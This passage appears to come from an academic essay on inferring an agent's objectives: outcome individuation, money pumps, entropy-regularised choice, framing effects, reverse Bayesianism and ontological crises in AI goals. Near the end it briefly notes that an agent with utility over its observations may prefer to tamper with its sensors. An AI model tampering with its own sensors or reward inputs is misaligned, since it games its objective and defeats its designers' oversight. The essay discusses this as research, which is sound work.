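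Observing more choices between these activities won't rule out any of the 90 rankings, because Maurice can never face the missing comparisons. He can't choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down mountaineering. Buchak therefore sees a problem at both extremes, since no utility function fits Maurice with the coarse outcomes, while so many fit with the finest ones that an observer learns little about what he wants. With the finest outcomes, the observer also can't infer anything from a choice in one setting about a slightly different setting.

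### Limits on splitting outcomes

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If refusing to go mountaineering really is cowardly, Maurice may distinguish his two ways of staying at home. Herb can't make a similar distinction, because a Fiat share pays the same return whichever share he turned down.

This rule separates the two cases, but an observer can apply it only by judging which concerns are reasonable. Filipović changes Maurice's story to show how difficult that can be. Suppose Maurice would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. Whether the feeling justifies a separate outcome depends on whether it changes how good the day is. But that seems to depend on whether it is rational for Maurice to care, which is what the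 rule was meant to settle. Broome's readers disagree even about the original story. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, whereas Filipović thinks that depends on whether staying is cowardly.

Mamou proposes instead that the agent's own concerns determine how outcomes are described. On this view, standard decision theory already assumes that the description contains everything relevant to the agent. If Maurice cares about cowardice, it was part of the outcomes from the start, so he can't add it later to excuse a cycle in his preferences. Decision theory then checks the preferences for consistency, while determining which descriptions are correct requires a separate theory.

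This prevents an agent from inventing distinctions afterwards, but Filipović objects that it still excuses Herb, who cares a great deal about which shares are side by side. An agent with cyclic preferences usually has some reason for valuing an outcome differently in different comparisons. If every such reason justifies treating one outcome as several, hardly any cycles remain. Excluding some of the agent's reasons avoids this, but requires a theory of which reasons count.

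The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that asks Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying involved no cowardice. Maurice can never face that choice, but his ranking implies that he should say yes. Filipović replies that Herb could answer the corresponding questions just as consistently. Mamou objects that people whose choices make sense can also fail the test. In his example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Rome is therefore the outcome that should be split for her, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case.

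### When a redescription predicts new choices

Mauricette is also useful for a different purpose. Her three choices are identical to Maurice's, but the reasons behind them lead to different predictions.

| | Maurice | Mauricette |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to split | Home | Rome |
| Best outcome | Home, when mountaineering wasn't available | Rome, when home wasn't available |
| Worst outcome | Home, when mountaineering was available | Rome, when home was available |
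| Choice when all three are available | Rome | Mountaineering |
| Offer to avoid | Mountaineering, when choosing between home and Rome | Home, when choosing between Rome and mountaineering |

When all three options are available, staying at home would make Maurice a coward, so he goes to Rome. Going to Rome would make Mauricette homesick, so she goes mountaineering. If we had distinguished outcomes only by which alternative was turned down, we couldn't have predicted either choice, because staying at home after turning down *both* trips would be another new outcome.

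The last row gives a stricter test. If fear of cowardice explains Maurice's choices, an invitation to go mountaineering makes him worse off, so he should be willing to pay a little to avoid being invited. The same test applies to Herb. If he only wants a high return and has lost track of his comparisons, he has no reason to pay to keep Volkswagen off the list. If he does pay, his odd feelings about shares are real preferences, however foolish.

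A redescription predicts something when the feature it adds also occurs in other choices. For example, cowardice could also affect whether Maurice goes on a roller coaster. Mamou retells a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. If politeness is the reason, the guest will take the big apple when shopping alone.

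Shah's utility function doesn't help in this way, because the observer has to know the behaviour before writing the function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests comparing the lengths of two computer programs that predict a twitching robot. One repeatedly prints "it twitches again". The other models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and selects the twitch because the actual consequences have a utility of 1. The second program is longer and no more accurate. For a chess program like the one described earlier, the goal-based description could be shorter.

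We can also make the claim testable by defining utility only over final states. *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers agents that care only about the final state. If such an agent's choices between final states never form a cycle, we can rank those states and model the agent as aiming for the best one it can reach. No such ranking fits a delivery robot that leaves parcels in the hall rather than the porch, in the porch rather than the shed, and in the shed rather than the hall. The observer still needs a reason to think the agent cares only about final states, such as knowing that its designers rewarded nothing else.

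Without that restriction, it is hard to tell whether an agent that appears to be exploited really is. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of an airline claiming to have money-pumped its passengers because they paid to end up where they started, even though the passengers wanted the trip.

Maurice's case is less clear. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering holiday, and a trader charges him a small fee to swap it for Rome, then another to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader now offers mountaineering again. Refusing would be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee and is back where he began. Broome compares this to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back, because the last offer itself made staying at home worse. Filipović answers that the trader had no unfair advantage, so splitting the outcomes makes Maurice's preferences transitive without protecting his money. But if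 Maurice knows the third offer is coming, he can stop at Rome, having paid one fee for a trip he prefers to mountaineering.

Filipović's own solution is to stop distinguishing outcomes by what the agent turned down. In his view, outcomes should be things that an agent can choose and exchange regardless of what else is on offer. A stolen $100 may still differ from a gift of $100, because that difference doesn't depend on the alternatives. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational. He rejects transitivity as a universal requirement and suggests that such an agent could follow another rule, such as taking the first acceptable option, which would prevent the circular trades. But if Maurice finds all three activities acceptable, his choice depends only on which one comes up first, not on his preferences among them. An observer looking for a hidden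 objective would then find neither a utility function over the three activities nor any sign of the reasons that explained his original choices.

### Counting the same option twice

The list of options also needs rules. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes that an option must be something the agent can bring about, and that the list must distinguish every act open to the agent. The list should not include both a broad option and a more specific version of it. If someone can raise either hand, the list should include raising the left and raising the right, but not "raise a hand" as a third option. The description must also leave out facts that the agent doesn't know. Someone who finds an unfamiliar berry can choose to eat it, but "eat a harmless blueberry" is not an option if, for all they know, the berry is poisonous.

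These conditions still allow very long lists. A commuter who can take a red bus or a blue bus has two options, even if both go to the same place at the same time. Listing both makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility, because listing the best option twice doesn't make any other option better. It does make a difference if the agent's objective includes an entropy term.

Suppose a commuter finds a car and a red bus equally good. The logit rule gives each a 1/2 probability of being chosen. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, but there are now three equally good options, so the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/3. Most people would expect the car to stay at 1/2 and the two kinds of bus to share the rest.

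The entropy of the same behaviour depends on which list we use.

| Behaviour | Entropy if the list is car, bus | Entropy if the list is car, red bus, blue bus |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1/2, each bus 1/4 | 0.693 | 1.040 |
| Car 1/3, each bus 1/3 | 0.637 | 1.099 |

The first row is better on the short list and the second is better on the long one because entropy is additive. The long list adds 0.693, for the choice between two colours, times the probability that the commuter takes a bus. An agent that maximises the total will therefore take the bus more often.

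Pitis credits the original objection to the economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and gives a version with a language model. The model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The logit rule gives the paraphrases a total probability of 10/11, or 91 percent, and the other answer 9 percent.

This can also mislead someone trying to infer the model's objective. An observer who groups the answers by meaning sees two options, one of which the model chooses ten times as often as the other. Under the logit rule, this observer infers a utility difference of log(10)/β, or 2.30 at β = 1. An observer who applies the same rule to the same data but counts all 11 answers separately infers a difference of zero. Pitis also cites work by Wanqiao Xu and colleagues showing that near-duplicates can cause ranking errors in reward models, which developers train on people's preferences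 between answers.

Appealing to IIA doesn't resolve this, since it treats near-copies as separate alternatives.

### Choices along a continuous scale

When options vary continuously, there may be no natural way to count them. Suppose a baker makes square cakes with sides of up to one metre, and finds every size equally good. With an entropy term in the objective, the baker does best by spreading the choices evenly. Spreading them evenly over side length gives a side shorter than 0.5 metres half the time. But the baker could equally describe the cakes by area, and an even spread over area gives a side that short only a quarter of the time, because a cake with a side of 0.5 metres has an area of 0.25 square metres.

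Neither length nor area is the more correct scale. Dividing the range of sizes into small steps doesn't help, because equal steps of length are unequal steps of area. The entropy also grows without limit as the steps get smaller. Ten equally likely sizes have an entropy of 2.30 nats, and 1,000 have an entropy of 6.91 nats.

Pitis notes that a continuous version of the logit rule needs a *measure*, a rule for how much of the range counts as the same amount of choice. Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method with an entropy term, uses ordinary length, area or volume in the coordinates the designer chose for the actions. A machine that sets the speed of a wheel and one that sets the square of the speed could therefore behave differently, even if they can make the same movements and receive the same rewards.

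### Grouping similar options

McFadden's *nested logit* model, published in 1978, sorts options into groups called nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an option within it, following a logit rule each time. The value V of a nest is the log-sum-exp of its options, (1/β) log Σ exp(βu), where β is the parameter for choices within the nest. The agent chooses each nest with probability proportional to exp(μV), where μ is a separate parameter.

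If the two buses are in one nest, the car is in another, and all three utilities are zero, then the bus nest has a value of log(2)/β and the car has a value of zero. The odds of taking a bus rather than the car are therefore 2^(μ/β).

| μ/β | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |

We can also write this as an objective with two entropy terms. Variety between cars and buses has weight 1/μ, and variety between colours has weight 1/β. When μ is smaller than β, the commuter gains less from varying the colour than from varying the type of vehicle.

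An observer who sees choices both before and after the painting can estimate μ/β. The nests are harder to justify. Each option can belong to only one nest, but a tram could go with the buses because it is public transport or with a train because it runs on rails. For language models, someone would have to decide which answers mean the same thing. Pitis describes using nested logit in training on human feedback as an open direction.

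In 2014, the economists Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed *attribute rules*, in which options can share attributes. The agent first picks an attribute from those on the menu, with probability proportional to its weight, and then picks an option that has it. If "car" and "bus" have equal weight and colour has none, the agent chooses the car half the time, however many colours the buses come in. If each bus colour has a weight of 0.1 and the other two attributes have a weight of 1, adding a second bus colour reduces the car's share only from 1/2.1 to 1/2.2 (47.6 to 45.5 percent).

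Attribute rules replace a list of options with a list of attributes, and an observer who can add attributes freely can fit many choice patterns. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer showed that these rules cover essentially the same patterns as random utility models. The rules make sharper predictions only if the observer limits the attributes in advance.

Another solution is the penalty, described earlier, for departing from a reference distribution q. Suppose q gives the car 1/2 and the bus 1/2, and painting the buses splits the bus's share into two quarters. The commuter takes the car half the time before and after the painting, and the best attainable value stays at zero. The penalty also stays the same when the baker switches from length to area, as long as q still describes the same cakes.

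This works only if q divides its probability correctly. A language model that starts out equally likely to write any of Pitis's 11 answers will still favour the repeated one by 91 to 9. And if the observer can choose q after seeing the behaviour, the penalty explains nothing, because any agent is optimal if every option has the same utility and q equals the observed choice probabilities, just as any agent was optimal under Shah's utility function. Developers who train a language model to stay close to an earlier one can avoid this problem, because they can read q from the earlier model. For a commuter, the observer would need separate evidence of habits, such as how the person travels when half asleep.

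## Agents whose own picture of the problem changes

Agents, like observers, can change their description of the problem. A commuter who had considered only rain may remember that it could snow, or a physicist may replace one theory of matter with another. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from a fixed list of states, options and outcomes. They can apply before and after such a change, but they include no rule for how the agent's new utilities and probabilities should relate to the old ones.

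### One choice in two wordings

Sometimes only the wording of a problem changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with all 600 dying otherwise. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option, although it also left 200 people alive.

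No utility function over the number of survivors fits both majority choices. The first requires u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0), and the second requires the opposite. Adding random errors or an entropy term wouldn't explain the choices either, because if utility depended only on the number of survivors, the two groups should have taken the certain option about equally often.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose saving x lives is worth √x and losing x lives is worth −√x. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and the gamble is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2. In the other version, losing 400 people is worth −20 and the gamble is worth −16.3. One function fits both answers, but only if the agent sees "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes.

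Descriptions can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to consider together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The other two options together give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3 percent chose them. When another 86 people compared the two combinations, all of them picked the better one. People who treat the choices separately can therefore miss an improvement that everyone would accept when shown the combined outcomes.

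Wording affects the common ratio effect too. In one problem, players had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage and had to choose their second-stage option beforehand. Seventy-four percent chose a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $45. When Tversky and Kahneman instead stated the overall chances, 25 percent for $30 and 20 percent for $45, only 42 percent chose the $30. The two problems offer the same lotteries, so a utility function over lotteries can't explain the difference, even if it allows violations of the independence axiom.

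### Probabilities that depend on the list

An agent's beliefs can also depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) summarises a 2010 model of this by the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin. Each event has a weight, and the agent calculates the event's probability by dividing that weight by the total weight of all the events on the agent's list.

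Suppose an agent gives rain a weight of 3 and dry weather a weight of 2, and divides each weight by the total to get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Someone then mentions that dry weather can be cloudy or sunny, and the agent gives each of these a weight of 2. The total is now 7, so the probability of rain falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent now prefers to bet on dry weather instead of rain, even though it has learned nothing about tomorrow. If the weights of cloudy and sunny weather had added up to 2, its bets would have stayed the same.

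The model can be tested if the weights stay fixed. Rain should be 1.5 times as likely as cloudy weather on every list that includes both, even if the agent later divides sunny days into warm and cold ones. If the observer can choose new weights for every list, the model fits any set of probabilities.

### Misread menus

An agent may have stable preferences but misunderstand which options are available. In earlier models, including one of framing effects by the economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein, the agent considers only some of the available options. In *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), the agent may also consider options that aren't available. For example, an AI assistant asked for an interesting economics paper might recommend one from a political science journal.

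In their model, the agent replaces each menu with its own reading of it and takes the best option in that reading. The main restriction, *monotonicity*, is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the agent's reading. One of their examples works like a drinks assistant that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but reads "tea" as coffee, "coffee" as water and "water" as tea.

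| Menu | The assistant's reading | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee | Water | Water |
| Water | Tea | Tea |
| Tea, coffee | Coffee, water | Coffee |
| Coffee, water | Water, tea | Tea |
| Tea, water | Coffee, tea | Tea |
| All three | All three | Tea |

The assistant seems inconsistent because it picks coffee over tea, but picks tea when water is also available. An observer who knows that it has only mixed up the names can use the menus with one drink to work out how it reads the names, and then use the larger menus to work out its preferences.

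More generally, suppose an agent picks coffee from one menu and tea from a larger menu that includes everything on the first. Coffee was in the agent's reading of the smaller menu, so by monotonicity it was also in the agent's reading of the larger one, and so the agent must prefer tea to coffee. Kops and Tsakas prove that the model fits an agent's choices exactly when comparisons of this kind never form a cycle. But the comparisons may not determine the full ranking, and an assistant whose recommendations all match a person's preferences may still have preferences that differ from that person's.

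The model can't explain inconsistent choices by an agent that always picks something on the menu. Such an agent must pick tea when tea is the only option, so its reading of any menu with tea must include tea. The same is true of every other option, so the agent considers everything on the menu, and its choice must be the best option there. Kops and Tsakas show that such an agent satisfies the usual consistency condition for maximising a fixed preference. Misreading therefore can't explain the choices of Tversky's employer, which form a cycle but always come from the applicants on offer.

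Without monotonicity, the model can explain any pattern of choices, because the agent might see each menu as containing only the option it picks. But then we could infer nothing about the agent's preferences from its choices.

### Possibilities the agent had not considered

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the agent scales up the probabilities of the rest. In Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*, the agent becomes aware of new states and scales down the old probabilities by a common factor. Suppose a commuter gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, then realises that it might snow. If the commuter gives snow 0.2, they divide the remaining 0.8 in the old proportions, giving 0.48 to rain and 0.32 to dry weather. If they later ruled out snow, the probabilities would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

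Karni and Vierø derive this rule from preferences. They assume the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and ranks lotteries over familiar outcomes as before. It must also keep its preference between any two options that have the same outcome in the new states. The old utilities and the ratios between the old probabilities then stay the same.

The conditions barely constrain choices between options that differ in the new states. Suppose cycling to work has utility 3 in rain and 10 in dry weather, while taking the bus has 6 and 5. Before thinking of snow, the commuter prefers cycling, by 5.8 to 5.6. If cycling in snow has utility 0 and taking the bus has 5, the commuter now prefers the bus, by 5.48 to 4.64. The commuter has followed the rule, but nobody could have predicted the switch from the earlier choices, because they didn't reveal the probability of snow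 or the utility of cycling in it.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2018) proves that when the agent discovers new consequences, the model allows arbitrary reversals of preference between the available actions. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) responds that this criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself. Karni and Vierø define a state by what every available action would lead to. For someone who can cycle or take the bus, and can arrive on time or late, there are four states. Discovering that either journey could also end in injury raises the number to nine. Discovering a train instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

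Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model doesn't predict the probabilities of the new states, but point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't predict an agent's initial probabilities either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the new probabilities can be fully determined if the results of different actions are independent and the agent knows how likely each newly discovered result is. Independence is plausible for actions such as drilling for gas in one place and importing it from another, but less so for two ways of catching the same virus, since both risks depend on how common the virus is.

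Reverse Bayesianism is also controversial. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. The suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of their probabilities the same.

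The same can happen when the agent only divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose someone thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. They then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters, and think the cinema's owner will probably choose an easy film. If easy language has a probability of 0.8, and 70 percent of easy films but only 30 percent of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller becomes

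0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A defender of the rule could say that the person first became aware of language difficulty without changing the old ratio, and then drew a conclusion from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because no new evidence arrived between the two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into stages, but argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how beliefs should change in response. Reverse Bayesianism seems reasonable when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but the agent has to judge whether that is so.

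Schipper describes another way to break the rule. Suppose an agent is 60 percent confident that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and 40 percent confident that rain is twice as likely as dry weather. It acts on the view it is most confident in, so it treats rain and dry weather as equally likely. It then realises that either kind of weather could be windy. The first view splits into two versions with different chances of wind, each held with 30 percent confidence, while the second stays whole at 40 percent. The agent now acts as if rain is twice as likely as dry weather, although its confidence in each of the original views is unchanged. If it averaged the views instead, the probability of rain would stay at about 0.57.

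There is little experimental evidence on these questions so far. Schipper reports that an experiment he ran with a colleague could not reject the assumption that risk preferences stay the same as awareness grows. But the participants only discovered additional lottery outcomes, and such discoveries are unlikely to make anyone reconsider their other beliefs.

### A new model of the world

An agent may also replace its old states altogether. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

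De Blanc proposes translating each new state into one or more old states and using their utilities. If a new state corresponds to two old states with equal probability, its utility is the average of theirs. A computer program searches for the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best translation from ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponds about equally to the second and third squares of the old corridor. The search also found several less accurate translations that no small change would improve.

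The agent's earlier choices don't show that this translation is correct. Each goal below assigns utility 1 to the squares that satisfy it and 0 to the others.

| Goal | Best square out of four | Best square out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 4 | 5 |
| Stand three steps from the left end | 4 | 4 |
| Stand at least three steps from the left end | 4 | 4 or 5 |

All three goals give the same utility function on the old corridor, so the agent makes the same choices there however long we watch. The goals lead to different behaviour only in the new corridor. De Blanc finds the right end most plausible, but grants that one could make a case for the square next to it. The translation method chooses between the goals by comparing the structure of the two corridors, which doesn't tell us what the agent cared about.

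If we had watched the agent in corridors it knew had different lengths, we could have ruled out some of these goals. We can't do that when the new model includes things nobody had considered. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation to use on large models.

One way to avoid translation is to define utility over what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But such an agent may prefer to tamper with its sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) instead defines utility over the model of the world that the agent learns. In one example, the agent sees two changing variables and tries to match a third that it can't see. It could overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because that would make its guesses about the third variable worse.

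The designer of such an agent has to write the goal before knowing what the learned model will contain. In Hibbard's approach, the designer provides a specification, such as a description of a person whose health the agent should protect, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. The specification may fit nothing or several things. In the corridor, "the right end" and "the fourth square" would be equally good specifications as long as everyone believed there were four squares. If the agent then discovered a fifth, the designer's choice of words would determine where it went.

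### Tastes that justify earlier choices

People may also change their tastes to make their past decisions look better. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) consider Bob, who pays $100 for a ticket to a distant basketball game. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Bob goes anyway, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

In their theory, Bob has an ordinary utility function u, but can adopt another one, v, from a limited set of plausible tastes. He chooses both an action and a v to maximise

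(1 − γ)u + γ(v − v*),

where v* is the most he could have achieved according to v if he had made the best choices from the start, knowing about the storm. The number γ measures how much he cares about justifying himself.

Suppose the game is worth $180 to Bob and driving through the storm costs him the equivalent of $200. He can persuade himself that the game is worth any amount from $0 to $400.

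| Action | u | Best possible v − v* | Total when γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Go to the game | −120 | 0 | −60 |

If he stays at home, buying the ticket was a mistake whatever he thinks of basketball. If he goes and decides the game is worth at least $300, he can believe he was right to buy it. Going is better whenever γ is above 1/6.

A simple tendency to act on money already spent would not explain when this behaviour stops. If the ticket had been free, Bob would have no mistake to justify, so he would stay at home. He would also stay at home if the ticket had been free and he had lost $100 on an unexpected bill, because he never chose to lose that money. And if he had paid $100 for a financial contract that would cost him another $20 to use in a snowstorm, he wouldn't use it, because he couldn't plausibly have a taste for having less money.

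The theory therefore has a fixed objective behind Bob's changing tastes, and it makes testable predictions. It also predicts that people who have to state a belief before seeing new evidence will change their minds too little, compared with people who state a belief only afterwards. These predictions depend on limiting the tastes Bob can adopt. If he could become indifferent to everything, he could justify any past decision without changing his behaviour, and would simply maximise u. Eyster and colleagues prove that, with enough data on choices between menus of lotteries, an observer can infer both u and the set of available tastes.

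### What a fixed objective would have to predict

Shah's method always yields a fixed objective for an agent that chooses predictably, but in the disease problem it wouldn't predict how people would answer a third wording. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation does better because it predicts that a new wording will matter if it changes whether people see the outcomes as gains or losses.

A useful objective therefore needs a rule that connects one description of the problem to the next. We could estimate the rule from some changes and test it on others. For example, an observer could watch how a commuter's bets change after the commuter learns about snow and hail, then predict how they will change after the commuter learns about fog. We would need a similar record of earlier changes to the model of de Blanc's agent before we could say how the agent translates its goals.

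An entropy term over a fixed list doesn't provide such a rule. Suppose an agent chooses tea 60 percent of the time and coffee 40 percent, and cocoa is then added to the menu and takes 20 percent. Under the logit rule, tea falls to 48 percent and coffee to 32 percent. But this calculation applies only once cocoa is on the list. Until then, cocoa has no choice probability and adds nothing to the entropy, so the agent has no reason to look for it. An agent that randomises over small movements might discover cocoa by accident, but its objective would have assigned no value to finding it.

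Suppose two cafés both serve tea and coffee, and each drink is worth 1. The owner of the second café often invents new drinks. At β = 1, an agent that lists only tea and coffee values each café at 1.69, so it has no preference between them. Someone who wants to keep their options open might choose the second café, but they would need some expectation that the new drinks will be good. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents with such expectations, who assign a probability to discovering something unknown and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a category such as "everything else" without knowing all the possibilities, although they accept that agents can have beliefs about vaguely defined things.

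Adding "a new drink" to the list doesn't solve the problem for an agent with an entropy term. If the agent counts it as one option worth 1, the second café is worth 2.10. If it counts ten possible new drinks, each worth 1, the same café is worth 3.48. The agent can't know which count is right, because it doesn't know what the drinks are. It could avoid counting by using a reference distribution, but would then have to decide how much probability to give to drinks that nobody has invented yet.
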